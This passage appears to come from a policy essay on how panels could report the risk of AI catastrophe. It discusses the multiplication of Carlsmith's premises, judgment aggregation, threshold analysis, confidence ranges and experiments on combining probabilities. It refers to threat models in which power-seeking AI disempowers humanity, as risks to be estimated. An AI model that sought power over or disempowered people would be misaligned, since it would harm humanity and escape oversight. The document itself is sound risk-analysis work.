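Legal scholars first drew attention to this paradox in courts with several judges. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, describe a court that must find a defendant liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. The judges' votes follow the same pattern as the experts' votes above. The court finds the defendant liable if it votes on the two premises and draws the conclusion from the results, but not if it votes directly on liability. In another of their examples, three employees consider whether to give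 up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Two of the three think the danger is serious, two think the guard would work and two think the loss of pay is bearable, but each employee rejects one of these claims, so all three oppose the purchase.

The gap can be even larger with six premises. If each member of a six-person panel rejects a different premise, then five members accept any given premise, but nobody accepts the conclusion. A minister who read that over 80% of the experts supported each step of Carlsmith's argument would find it hard to believe that none of them accepted the whole argument.

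Better voting rules don't remove the difficulty. *The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009) reviews proofs that no method can meet a short list of reasonable demands when a group judges two claims and their combination. The method must accept any individually consistent opinions, always produce a complete and consistent collective view, give every member equal weight, and settle each claim by the same procedure, using only the members' opinions on that claim. A panel that grades its premises one at a time more or less follows the last demand. To stay consistent, a panel could derive the conclusion from its votes on the premises, or keep its vote on the conclusion and reject a premise that a majority supported.

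Drawing the conclusion from the premises could be more accurate than voting on it directly if the panel relies on the members who know most about each premise, perhaps its economists on incentives and its machine-learning researchers on alignment. But a majority vote on each premise counts every member equally, and the official cannot tell from the totals which members knew the subject.

List and Pettit deal only with yes-or-no judgements, but a similar problem affects panels that report the median probability for each premise. Say one expert gives two premises 90% and 10%, another gives them 10% and 90%, and a third gives both 50%. Each expert's second figure assumes that the first premise is true. The median for each premise is 50%, so an official who multiplies the medians gets 25%. The experts' own overall probabilities are 9%, 9% and 25%, and their median is 9%.

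Multiplying medians can also give too low a figure. If the three experts rate the two premises at 90% and 50%, 50% and 90%, and 20% and 20%, the medians are again 50% and the official again gets 25%, but the experts' own results are 45%, 45% and 4%, with a median of 45%. Multiplying medians is safe if the experts rank in the same order on every premise, so that whoever is most worried about timelines is also most worried about alignment, and so on. Otherwise the official needs each expert's complete set of ratings. Averages have the same problem. In the first example, the average rating of each premise is also 50%, so multiplying the averages gives 25%, but the experts' overall probabilities average about 14%.

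### Several routes to one catastrophe

Carlsmith's six premises describe one of several ways AI might lead to catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish AI systems that pursue unintended goals from harmful use by people, failures within organisations and competition that pushes developers to deploy unsafe systems. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, sort possible human extinctions by who intended to kill: a state, some other institution, an individual, an AI system or nobody. They observe that humanity must avoid all five to survive.

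The probability of catastrophe falls with each extra step that a route requires and rises with each extra route. If there are three independent routes and each has a 5% chance of leading to catastrophe, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%, which leaves about a 14% chance of catastrophe. If a critic then conclusively refutes one premise of the first route, for example by proving that alignment is easy, that route is ruled out, but the overall probability falls only to about 10%. A company that cited the refutation as proof that AI is safe would be mistaken, and component ratings for a single route would not prevent that mistake.

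Sienicki and Sienicki also warn against the opposite mistake of treating evidence for one step of a route as evidence for the whole route. They advise analysts to look for weaknesses that several routes share. If all three routes depended on governments being unable to halt a dangerous deployment, they would tend to happen or fail together, and their total probability could be as low as 5%. If no two of them could happen together, it would be 15%. For small probabilities like these, uncertainty about how the routes are connected matters less than it does for a chain of free-standing premises.

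Even a catastrophe caused by power-seeking AI could happen without all six of Carlsmith's premises being true. Someone might build the systems out of scientific curiosity despite weak commercial incentives, or systems lacking one of the three properties might still seek power. For this reason, Carlsmith treats the product of the ratings as a lower limit and would add perhaps one or two percentage points to it.

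List and Pettit's paradox can also appear in reverse. If one expert thinks only the first route will lead to catastrophe, another thinks only the second will, and a third thinks neither will, a majority rejects each route even though two of the three expect a catastrophe. An official who saw only the votes on each route would wrongly conclude that most of the experts don't expect one.

In a commentary on *AI Survival Stories*, the philosopher Leonard Dung proposes using arguments like Carlsmith's to set a lower limit on the risk and lists of survival stories to set an upper limit. An argument like Carlsmith's tends to underestimate the risk because it leaves out other ways to fail, while a list of survival stories tends to overestimate it because it leaves out other ways to survive. Dung's example of an easily neglected way to survive is a world with many powerful AI systems, some of them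 hostile to human interests, in which none can seize control because the others would stop it. Adding a final entry for "everything else" doesn't help much, since nobody can estimate the probability of scenarios they haven't considered. If the lower limit came out above the upper one, Dung would treat that as a sign of error.

Listing the omitted routes is a useful check that a panel could carry out with little effort. But the limits hold only if the ratings behind them are right. If Carlsmith's 40% for disempowerment should have been 4%, the supposed lower limit of 5% would be ten times too high for the route it describes, and listing omitted routes would not reveal the mistake.

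### What a panel would have to publish

The panel has to state whether each rating assumes the earlier premises, and give probabilities or narrow ranges instead of broad terms, so that the official can combine the ratings correctly. It can add confidence levels to show how well supported the figures are, but not to replace them. It should publish each member's full set of ratings, without names if necessary, so that readers can multiply each member's ratings together before taking the median. It also has to say which routes to catastrophe the premises cover, how far those routes depend on one another, and roughly how much risk it thinks lies outside them.

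A panel that did all this would in effect have published its members' overall probabilities, because any journalist could multiply the component probabilities. Omitting the result would achieve little, and the panel would lose the chance to explain how far to trust it. The panel could hide the result only by withholding something readers need to interpret the components.

The panel may have no rating for one of the premises. If it accepted Carlsmith's other five figures but thought nobody could put a probability on disempowerment, it could still multiply the five and tell the minister that the risk by this route is at most 13%.

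## Whether a decision can be made without an overall probability

A minister who knows only that the risk of an AI catastrophe is below 13% may still know enough to decide on a particular measure, depending on what it would cost and how much of the risk it would remove.

### The threshold for one measure

Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss L and has probability p if the government does nothing. A measure costs C and removes a fraction r of that probability. It prevents an expected loss of p × r × L, so it pays if:

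p > C / (r × L)

Suppose an inspection programme for AI companies would cost $50 billion and remove a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe that would cost $100 trillion, a little less than the world produces in a year. On these made-up figures, the programme is worth funding if the risk is above 0.5%, so a minister deciding whether to fund it need not know whether the risk is 2% or 20%. A minister who rejects it is acting as though the risk were below 0.5%, even if nobody has given an estimate.

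Other measures have other thresholds. With the same loss of $100 trillion, they are:

| Cost of the measure | Removes 1% of the risk | Removes 10% | Removes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 5% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| $500 billion | 50% | 5% | 1% |
| $5 trillion | Never pays | 50% | 10% |

Rating Carlsmith's premises with likelihood terms would put the risk from power-seeking AI between 0.7% and 19%. If three measures with these costs each removed a tenth of that risk, an official could approve the cheapest and reject the most expensive. The range would not settle whether to approve the $500 billion measure, because it includes that measure's threshold of 5%, which happens to match Carlsmith's original estimate. A risk researcher quoted in the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's newsletter recommends working out such thresholds first, because the probability of doom matters only for particular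 decisions.

US regulators call this break-even or threshold analysis, and they have used it for terrorism, where probabilities are also hard to estimate. According to the National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018), the Department of Homeland Security relied on it in much of its recent analysis of major counter-terrorism rules. RAND applied it to a rule on travel documents at US land borders, using a probabilistic model of terrorist attacks. An analyst who has an estimate of the risk can also use the formula to calculate how effective a measure must be. If the risk of an AI catastrophe is 5%, the $50 billion programme has to remove at least 1% of that risk to break even.

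Sunstein, a legal scholar who once ran the White House office that reviews regulations, wants agencies to quantify what they can, admit what they cannot, and use break-even analysis to decide. Legal Planet's *Cost Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) explains why that office needs a method like this. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis works when officials can quantify the probability of harm with reasonable confidence, but decision scientists have not agreed on how to handle possible catastrophes when officials can't do that.

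A threshold is only as reliable as the other figures in the formula, and L is especially hard to settle. If the minister counted everyone who might ever be born and made the loss a thousand times larger, the $50 billion programme would be worth funding at a risk of 0.0005%, and so would almost any other measure that had some effect. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of God's existence makes belief rational because the stakes are infinite. They also point out that if billions of lives are at stake, a 1% risk is enough to make halting AI development look reasonable. L is largely a value judgement, so the minister should choose it, and should probably check whether a much smaller figure would change the decision.

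The probability used to judge a measure must also be the probability of catastrophe without that measure. A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gives the example of an asteroid that people would certainly deflect. The chance of impact is close to zero, but only because somebody will pay for the deflection. The reader doubts that anyone can define the corresponding risk without safety measures for AI, since companies make their systems more controllable in order to sell them. A panel can at least state what it assumes companies and governments will do anyway.

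### Policies that help at any level of risk

Narayanan and Kapoor would avoid the threshold. They want governments to choose policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm "even if the risk is negligible". Such a policy must have benefits that don't depend on preventing a catastrophe, such as less fraud or fewer cyberattacks. If those benefits are worth B, the threshold becomes (C − B) / (r × L). When B is larger than C, the threshold is below zero, so the policy does more good than harm at any level of risk.

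Narayanan and Kapoor tried to identify such policies with three people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely fast AI progress. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, those three gave median dates between 2030 and 2035 for AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI systems at many jobs for at least another 50 years. Yet both sides wanted developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test AI systems, and governments to hire people who understand them. They also supported stronger whistleblower protection and more alignment research, and agreed that current AI systems should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons.

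Most of these measures cost little compared with the losses in the table, and several would also help against ordinary misconduct or faulty products. But the two sides agreed on what to do without saying how much to spend. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million and someone who puts it at 20% can both support alignment research and still disagree about whether to spend $100 million or $100 billion on it.

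The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, used a more formal procedure in *AI Preparedness*. It began with more than forty policies for Europe and five scenarios, in which AI progress slows, AI systems fully automate their own research, a few companies dominate, the United States and China race, or countries cooperate after an accident or a credible warning. Evaluators judged how well each policy would work across the scenarios, along with its urgency, difficulty and political prospects, and CFG kept twenty. Safety research made the list because CFG considers it essential if AI automates its own research and still valuable if progress slows.

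"Valuable" is a weaker standard than "worth the cost", and CFG did not calculate whether each policy would meet the stricter standard in each scenario. It also preferred policies that were politically feasible and not specific to one scenario. This is a sensible way to find measures governments could adopt soon, but it tends to exclude drastic measures that would be worthwhile only if the danger were great. AI Futures Project makes a related criticism of Narayanan and Kapoor's work, arguing that governments should prepare even for risks that are not immediate.

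A costly restriction will usually fail Narayanan and Kapoor's test. Suppose the $50 billion inspection programme has no other benefits, and plausible estimates of the risk run from 0.1% to 20%. At 0.1%, the programme prevents an expected loss of $10 billion, so the country is $40 billion worse off. At 20%, it prevents an expected loss of $2 trillion. If policymakers accepted only policies that are worth their cost at the lowest estimate, they would reject the programme, giving up a possible gain of almost $2 trillion to avoid a possible loss of $40 billion. Narayanan and Kapoor would put the burden of proof on whoever wants the programme, but that doesn't show that the programme isn't worth its cost.

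Other policies are worthwhile only if the risk is low. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked whether governments should also make sure that their policies help if the risk is high. CFG's list includes special zones for building data centres, which could make Europe more competitive but might also lead to dangerous systems sooner. If such a policy produced $100 billion of net economic benefits and increased the risk by a hundredth of its existing level, it would be worthwhile only if the existing risk were below 10%.

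If restricting AI development would make a catastrophe more likely, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, a restriction that also costs money is a mistake however high the risk is, so policymakers can reject it without an overall probability. But Narayanan and Kapoor would need good evidence about the effect of restrictions. As the same reader objected, people who think the risk is so hard to estimate can't be very confident about what would increase it.

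### Ranges that widen with confidence

Policymakers often get a range and a confidence level instead of a probability. Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2017), in *Climate Change Assessments*, ask how a government could use findings that the climate panel reports this way. In standard decision theory, a person multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and chooses the action with the highest total. This method requires exact probabilities and does not use confidence levels.

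Suppose a gambler has seen one coin land heads in about half of 1,000 tosses and knows nothing about another coin. If forced to give a probability of heads, the gambler might say 50% for both, but it seems reasonable to prefer a bet on the familiar coin. Standard theory does not allow that preference. Bradley and colleagues quote the philosopher John Broome, who would keep the theory anyway and do his best with the probabilities. They think policymakers may reasonably refuse to base an important decision on guesses made to satisfy a theory.

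One alternative is to consider every probability in a set and choose the action whose worst expected result is least bad. This rule can make people far too cautious if the set is wide. Other rules give more weight to the probabilities that deserve more confidence, but they need numerical weights, and the climate panel only ranks its confidence levels. Hill had proposed a model that needs only the ranking. It works in four steps:

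1. Experts sort the possible probability distributions by plausibility. A distribution assigns a probability to every range of values that the uncertain quantity might take.
2. They form nested sets. The smallest contains only the most plausible distributions, and each larger set adds less plausible ones. Experts can be more confident that a larger set contains the right distribution.
3. The policymaker decides how much confidence the decision requires, based on how much is at stake and how cautious the government wants to be.
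4. The policymaker takes the smallest set that provides that much confidence and applies a decision rule to it, such as choosing the action with the least bad worst case.

Bradley and colleagues compare building a nuclear plant near a town with boarding a bus without a ticket. Both may carry a small, uncertain chance of a bad outcome, perhaps below 1%. A passenger might reasonably act on a rough estimate of the chance of a fine, but a government should want much more confidence in its estimate of the chance of an accident.

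They illustrate the model with climate sensitivity, the warming from doubled carbon dioxide. In their example, the medium-confidence set contains two distributions. One gives almost no chance that sensitivity exceeds 6°C, and the other gives just under 10%. The range is therefore 0 to 10%, which matches the climate panel's "very unlikely" with medium confidence. The high-confidence set adds three less plausible distributions, one of which gives a 20% chance. The results for the two extremes are:

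| Climate sensitivity | Medium confidence | High confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Above 6°C | 0–10% | 0–20% |
| Below 1°C | 0–1% | 0–5% |

The climate panel gave only one confidence level for each outcome and did not publish all four ranges. Bradley and colleagues chose distributions that agreed with the panel's findings and derived the remaining ranges. They could not say anything about very high confidence because the panel had reported nothing at that level.

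Suppose a coastal city is considering a barrier that would be worth building only if the chance of climate sensitivity above 6°C were greater than 15%. If the city requires medium confidence, it should not build the barrier, because every probability in the medium-confidence range is below 15%. If it requires high confidence and uses the worst-case rule, it should build, because the high-confidence range extends to 20%. The science is the same in both cases, so the different decisions result from the city's attitude to risk.

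Higher stakes do not always favour a precaution, though. If restricting AI could do great harm, for example by delaying medical treatments or letting a less careful developer take the lead, a wider set would include distributions under which the restriction has the worst result. The model doesn't settle Narayanan and Kapoor's dispute with people who want restrictions, but it separates the sets of distributions, which experts supply, from the stakes and the level of caution, which the government supplies.

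For this reason, Bradley and colleagues recommend that the climate panel report the same outcome at more than one confidence level where the evidence allows. A panel that gives only one level has to choose between a narrow range and a wider one that it holds with more confidence, and readers may take its choice as a sign of how cautious they should be. Policymakers could tell the panel at the start which levels they would find most useful. An AI panel could likewise report, using invented figures here, that the risk is 0.2% to 2% with medium confidence and 0% to 8% with high confidence.

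The model does not require an exact overall probability, but component ratings alone are still not enough. Separate ratings do not determine the joint probability, however confident the experts are in each one. Two groups of experts may also mean different things by "high confidence", and Bradley and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has developed a common scale. A minister using their model for AI would need a probability range for the catastrophe itself.

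### Harris's objection and the reply

Harris, in *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework*, argues that the climate panel could not build these nested sets coherently. The sets would make sense if the distributions were candidates for the true physical chances and confidence expressed how sure the panel was that the right one was in the set. But published estimates of climate sensitivity mostly reflect incomplete knowledge rather than chance in the climate system.

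The distributions might instead represent what the panel's authors could reasonably believe, given all the evidence. The panel would then need many distributions that each took account of everything known, and hardly any exist. Sherwood and colleagues made one of the first serious attempts in 2020 for climate sensitivity, which scientists have studied far more than most other quantities, such as monsoon rainfall. Even if the panel had the distributions, Harris knows of no principled way to rank them. Two distributions may differ only because they rest on different starting assumptions, and it is unclear what would make one assumption more plausible than the other.

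The panel could avoid this work by sorting the distributions that separate studies have published, but Harris thinks the result would be meaningless. One study may use evidence from the distant past and another the warming since the nineteenth century, so neither represents anyone's view of all the evidence. Scientists should combine such studies. If two independent kinds of evidence each suggest that a climate sensitivity below 2°C is improbable, together they make it even less probable. A range wide enough to cover both studies would miss this. In its Sixth Assessment Report, the climate panel combined the evidence and concluded that sensitivity was likely between 2.5°C and 4°C.

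Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2025), in *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment*, reply that Harris misunderstood them in two ways. They defend giving a wider range in exchange for more confidence, and attribute opposition to this to an "overzealous Bayesianism" that does not suit the climate panel's work. They also deny having committed themselves to any particular procedure for producing confidence judgements, and point out that the Sixth Assessment Report used a version of the procedure Harris criticised.

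They may be thinking of its sea-level projections. *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users* describes how the climate panel used "p-boxes", limits that enclose a family of probability distributions. If the panel has already worked with sets of distributions, the method can't be wholly impractical. But Harris's question about what the resulting ranges mean remains open. Dethier suggests that the panel's likelihood terms express only how compatible a hypothesis is with the evidence, by some scoring method. A minister would need a further reason to multiply such a score by a loss in dollars.

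One of Harris's objections is easier to meet for AI. If each member of a panel gives a probability of catastrophe, every figure is at least somebody's judgement of all the evidence, unlike a distribution from a single climate study. Ranking the figures is harder, because the panel would have to decide whose judgement was more plausible before placing one member's 0.1% in the inner set and another's 20% in the outer one, and it would have no record of past catastrophes to help it. It could more easily publish the full spread of opinion without the nested sets, though the thresholds for many measures would then fall within that spread.

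### Which decisions need an overall judgement

Component ratings can be enough when a government has already fixed its safety budget and is deciding how to spend it. If two measures cost the same and reduce the risk of the same catastrophe, the government should choose the one that removes the larger share of the risk, however likely or large the loss is. The components also show where a measure would act. Suppose a research programme would lower the probability that alignment is difficult from Carlsmith's 40% to 36% and leave the other conditional ratings unchanged. It would remove a tenth of the risk by that route, whatever the total risk is.

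A government may also want to prevent a harm that comes earlier in the chain. Carlsmith's fourth premise is that AI systems cause damage on the order of a trillion dollars or more, and the probabilities of the first four premises multiply to about 13.5%. A measure that cost $5 billion and removed a tenth of that risk would be worth its cost if the probability were above 5%, even if humans never permanently lost control of AI. The minister could approve it without a rating for disempowerment, the premise with the least evidence. The panel would still have to combine four premises, but it would have much more evidence for those than for disempowerment.

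The minister needs an overall judgement to decide how large the safety budget should be, or whether to spend money on AI safety that could go to preventing pandemics. The minister also needs one to decide on a restriction whose only large benefit is a lower risk of catastrophe. A halt to large training runs that cost $5 trillion and removed half the risk would be worthwhile only if the probability of catastrophe were above 10%. A very low grade for one premise could show that the probability of catastrophe through power-seeking AI is below 10%, but high grades for several premises would not show that the overall probability is above 10%.

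Even then, the panel may not need a precise estimate of the overall probability. If it accepted Carlsmith's other five figures, the $50 billion inspection programme would be worth its cost as long as the chance of disempowerment, given the earlier failures, was above about 4%. Experts who would refuse to estimate that chance might still agree that it was above 4%. If they could not agree even on that, the minister would have to decide how cautious to be, knowing that the panel could not settle the question.

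## Experiments on how readers and policymakers combine ratings

Critics of component ratings doubt that officials, or journalists on deadline, will know to multiply a panel's six conditional probabilities. Psychologists have tested people on smaller versions of this task since the 1970s. Most participants were students or paid volunteers, but researchers also tested government negotiators at one UN conference.

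### The chance that several things all happen

In *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel offered people a choice between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a series of such events. People overestimated the chance that every event in a series would happen and underestimated the chance that at least one would. In both cases their judgements stayed too close to the probability of the single events.

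The first mistake leads readers to overestimate the risk from a chain such as Carlsmith's six premises, and the second leads them to underestimate the total risk from several routes to catastrophe. In a developer's safety case, the first mistake makes a system look safer than it is.

People can make large errors even when they estimate the chance of just two events happening together. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, had 29 students at the University of Basel watch a computer draw marbles from five boxes. The students then estimated the chance of drawing a certain kind of marble from one box, or certain kinds from two boxes at once. Their estimates were too high by 3 or 4 percentage points on average for one box, and by 17 or 18 points for two. About half the time, they gave the pair of events a higher probability than one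 of the two events alone, although a pair can't be more probable than either event in it. After a second round of draws, they ranked the pairs by probability more accurately but overestimated them by nearly as much as before.

Most of the students whose answers were consistent enough to analyse seemed to take a weighted average. Nilsson and colleagues modelled this with a weight of 80% on the lower probability and 20% on the higher. For independent events with probabilities of 40% and 80%, that gives 48% instead of the correct 32%. An average cannot be lower than the lowest number in it, so the error tends to grow as a chain gets longer. A reader who took a plain average of Carlsmith's six ratings would put the risk at 64% instead of 5%. The students never had to combine six figures, and people who do might use another method, but any average would give at least 40%.

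Experience with probabilities doesn't seem to prevent this error. Juslin (2015), in *Controlled information integration and bayesian inference*, describes studies of people who had bet on football at least a couple of times a month for ten years or more. They converted odds into probabilities very accurately and allowed for the bookmakers' profit margin. But when researchers added a likely result to an unlikely one, the bettors thought the combined bet was more probable than the unlikely result alone and would pay more for it, even though adding a result can only make a bet harder to win. Members of an expert panel might likewise rate each premise well but misjudge what the premises jointly imply.

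Unlike marble draws and football matches, an AI catastrophe has neither known odds nor a long record. In *The Probabilities of Unique Events*, Khemlani and colleagues asked 39 people to consider pairs of one-off events and estimate the chance of each event and of both happening. On 56% of trials, the three estimates could not all be right, however the events were related, and every participant gave at least one such set. These inconsistencies were more common when the question about both events came first (62%) than when it came last (51%). Rating the components first may therefore make people's estimates slightly more consistent.

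Psychologists disagree about what causes the conjunction fallacy. Costello and Watts (2017), in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates*, argue that people reason roughly in line with probability theory but with random noise in their judgements. They point out that the error is very rare for some pairs of events and occurs at least 80% of the time for others. Nilsson and colleagues found no relationship between how inconsistently students answered and how many errors they made. Beyth-Marom (1981), in *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, concluded that people use different strategies in different situations. A panel therefore can't adjust its ratings by a fixed amount to offset readers' exaggeration.

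### When averaging is good enough

Juslin, Nilsson and Winman defended averaging in 2009. As Juslin restates their argument, people often know the separate probabilities only roughly, perhaps from a handful of cases, and averaging such noisy figures is often as accurate as following probability theory. If one rating is twice as high as it should be, the product is also twice as high, but the average is off by a smaller factor. In a report on the research, Juslin calls this kind of combination "surprisingly efficient". Expert ratings of AI risk are certainly noisy, so any case against averaging them should address this argument.

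Whether averaging is good enough depends on what the reader wants to know. In the marble experiment, students who averaged ranked the pairs about as well as students who multiplied, but they overestimated the probabilities. A minister who only had to decide which of two dangers was more probable might therefore do well enough by averaging, at least if both arguments had the same number of steps. But a minister who has to decide whether a risk exceeds the threshold for some measure needs an accurate probability, and averaging would not give a good estimate of it even if Carlsmith's ratings were noisy. If the 40% for disempowerment should have been 20% or 60%, the product would be 2.6% or 7.7%, while the average would be 61% or 68%.

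Another shortcut is to add up the chances that each step fails, which works well when each step is very likely to hold. Juslin, Lindskog and Mayerhofer (2015), in *Is there something special with probabilities?*, showed people a production line with four independent steps. In one version, participants saw the chance of an error at each step and estimated the chance of at least one error. In the other, they saw the chance that each step would go right and estimated the chance that all four would. With error rates of 5%, 2%, 0% and 1%, the chance of at least one error is 7.8%, and adding the rates gives 8%.

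Three experiments with this task suggested that people had some sense of how the total should change but could multiply the figures only in the simplest cases. Instead, they added or averaged the figures in various ways, which Juslin and colleagues found surprisingly accurate. They combined the figures correctly and consistently only when the problem called for addition.

Safety engineers add up doubts in this way, and the result is nearly exact when the total is below about 20%. A developer with a strong safety case could therefore state the doubt about each component and let executives add them up. The doubts in Carlsmith's six ratings add up to 215%, so readers of that argument have to multiply the ratings instead.

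### Readers with the figures in front of them

An official could usually look at the component ratings while judging the whole, whereas the Basel students had to work from memory. In a second experiment, Nilsson and colleagues let about half of 41 students see their own estimates for the single boxes while they judged the pairs. These students overestimated the pairs by 8 percentage points on average, compared with 20 for the rest. But the benefit varied between students. By the last round, 8 of the 20 who could see their estimates gave impossible answers less than 10% of the time, and 6 gave them more than 90% of the time.

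In *How general is the natural frequency effect?*, Stegmüller, Binder and Krauss (2024) gave 335 students in Bavaria an even easier task, with all the figures they needed, a calculator and as much time as they liked. In one problem, 2% of the women who attend a screening have breast cancer, and 80% of the women with cancer test positive. The students had to find the probability that a woman has cancer and tests positive, which is 2% × 80%, or 1.6%. The 80% is a conditional probability, like Carlsmith's later ratings.

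Each student answered four questions of this kind about each problem, and most got either all four right or all four wrong. They had calculators, so they probably struggled to know what to calculate. They did much better with a diagram or table that already contained the joint probability, because they only had to find it. In an earlier study that Stegmüller and colleagues cite, 16% of participants answered correctly from a text and 78% from a table. The text included an unnecessary figure, and earlier questions may have led participants to expect a different problem, so people may find the multiplication easier than the 16% suggests. Even so, a panel that wants readers to know the product of its ratings should print it.

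Stegmüller and colleagues also describe a trial in which the court made the opposite mistake and got a probability that was too low. After two of her infants died, a court convicted Sally Clark of murdering them, and she spent three years in prison. About one infant in 8,500 dies of sudden infant death syndrome. The court multiplied that figure by itself and put the chance of two such deaths at about one in 72 million. That calculation assumes the deaths are independent, but a second death is about 4.3 times as likely after a first. The corrected figure is about one in 17 million, which is still tiny, so Stegmüller and colleagues don't think this error alone explains the conviction. They add that very improbable things do sometimes happen.

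The court's arithmetic was sound, but it treated an unconditional probability as a conditional one. An official who multiplied unconditional ratings of Carlsmith's premises would make the same mistake.

### Two forecasts of "likely"

A minister may also hear from several advisers about the same claim. In *Combining Probability Forecasts*, Mislavsky and Gaertig (2022) studied how people combine such advice, using eight experiments with 7,334 participants. When two advisers each gave a 60% chance, people tended to average the figures and stay near 60%, but when both said "likely", people were more inclined to conclude that the event was "very likely". The difference appeared for probabilities above and below 50%, for real and hypothetical events, and in consumer choices.

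In *Combining verbal forecasts*, Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre suspected that the effect came from the direction of the wording rather than from how high the probability was. "There is a chance" draws attention to the possibility that something will happen, while "it is not certain" draws attention to the possibility that it won't. They asked 597 people in the United Kingdom and Ireland to rate from 1 to 10 how likely a share price was to rise, once after hearing from one analyst and again after a second analyst said the same thing in the same words. They also asked participants what probability the phrases conveyed.

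| What both analysts said | Probability the phrase conveyed | Average change after the second analyst |
|---|---|---|
| "Rather likely" | 68% | +1.01 |
| "A chance" | 42% | +0.86 |
| "Not completely certain" | 52% | −0.52 |
| "Rather unlikely" | 27% | −0.66 |
| 60–70% | – | +0.50 |
| 30–40% | – | +0.55 |

Participants thought "a chance" meant a lower probability than "not completely certain", yet hearing "a chance" twice raised their ratings, while hearing "not completely certain" twice lowered them. Numerical forecasts had a weaker effect when repeated, whereas Mislavsky and Gaertig's results would suggest no effect. People thought a rise was more likely after two forecasts of 30–40% than after one.

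In a further experiment with 920 people, one analyst said there was "a chance" of a profit and another said it was "rather likely". People who judged the two phrases separately gave estimates averaging 50%, while people who judged them together averaged 54%. For "rather unlikely" and "not completely certain", the averages were 40% when judged separately and 33% when judged together. These shifts are modest, and in another experiment, with 477 people, the order in which the analysts spoke made much more difference than the wording.

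Becoming more confident when two advisers agree can be sensible if each has evidence the other lacks. In *Combining Forecasts From Advisors*, Strueder and Windschitl used a fictional tennis tournament to test whether people take this into account. Two scouts predicted how a randomly matched doubles pair would do. Either both scouts had watched both players, or each had watched a different one. In the first study, with 241 people, a second identical forecast moved estimates towards the nearer end of a 9-point scale by an average of 0.38 points if the scouts had separate evidence and 0.22 if they had the same evidence. It moved them by 0.45 points when the forecasts were in words and 0.15 when they were in numbers. A second study, with 238 people and scouts whose forecasts differed slightly, gave similar results. People allowed for shared evidence when the experimenters made it obvious, but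 a second forecast still affected them more in words than in numbers.

All these experiments concern several forecasts of one event, not a chain of claims. If two panels each call it "likely" that alignment will be difficult, a reader may reasonably become surer that it will be. If one panel calls both alignment difficulty and disempowerment "likely", the reader should be no surer that both will happen than of each claim alone. Readers might wrongly become surer in this case too, but these results don't show that they do. Teigen and colleagues planned studies of joint events using the same phrases, but left them for a separate report.

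A reader also has to understand each rating before combining it with others. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, tested how well 1,202 people in Canada and the United States understood ratings on NATO's scale, where "likely" means 60% to 90%. After seeing the scale, participants read a fictional intelligence forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians and estimated the probability the analyst had in mind. Their estimates were closer to the intended range when the forecast gave the numbers than when it gave only the word. Giving both was no better than giving the numbers alone.

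Mandel and Irwin also review experiments by the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues, who used sentences from the climate panel's reports. Readers interpreted the likelihood terms more accurately when the numerical range appeared beside each term than when they had to consult a separate table. Later studies found the same in 24 countries and 17 languages. An AI panel could put ranges beside its own terms with almost no effort.

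### Negotiators at the Paris climate conference

Students and online volunteers may be poor stand-ins for a minister. In 2015 the economists Loïc Berger and Valentina Bosetti tested policymakers at COP21, the UN conference that produced the Paris climate agreement. Berger and Bosetti, in *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?*, report on 80 of them from 49 countries, all directly involved in the negotiations. The policymakers could win money by betting on the colour of a ball from one of two urns. Everyone knew that the first urn held 50 red and 50 black balls. The experimenters paired it with each of three others:

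- an urn that was all red or all black, depending on the toss of a fair coin;
- an urn of unknown contents, which one "expert" said was all red and another said was all black;
- an urn with a known number of balls but an unknown mix of colours.

With the coin-toss urn, a bet on either colour has a 50% chance of winning, the same as with the first urn, so a person who works this out has no reason to prefer one to the other. Someone who gives the two experts equal weight also gets 50% for the urn they disagree about. In *Ellsberg re-revisited*, an earlier working paper on the experiment, Berger and Bosetti found that most participants, both policymakers and students, treated the coin toss as equivalent to the known urn but did not treat the disagreement between experts that way. They generally disliked uncertainty about which expert was right more than they disliked ordinary risk.

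The result is evidence that policymakers can combine at least some probabilities. But the task was about as easy as such a task can be, and Berger and Bosetti say the finding depends on the probabilities being simple. Policymakers with better quantitative skills, and those from the richer countries of the OECD, handled the coin toss much as the students did. Other policymakers handled it differently, so a panel that writes for every government can't assume that all its readers will combine probabilities correctly.

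The policymakers' reaction to the disagreeing experts is a problem for people who favour a single overall number. If half of a panel puts the risk of catastrophe at zero and half at 10%, the average is 5%, but many policymakers would probably feel differently about that 5% if they knew how the panel had reached it. Berger and Bosetti don't consider this attitude irrational, because it need not come from an inability to calculate, so the panel has another reason to report the disagreement along with the average.

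At the same conference, Bosetti, Weber and colleagues also tested how policymakers respond to a finished forecast (*COP21 climate negotiators' responses to climate model forecasts*). They questioned 217 policymakers, more than half of them active negotiators and eight of them heads of delegation. The participants first gave their own probabilities for four outcomes in 2100: warming of less than 2°C, 2 to 3°C, 3 to 4°C, and more than 4°C. Exactly one of these must happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100%, but only 18% of participants gave figures that did. The researchers had to rescale the rest.

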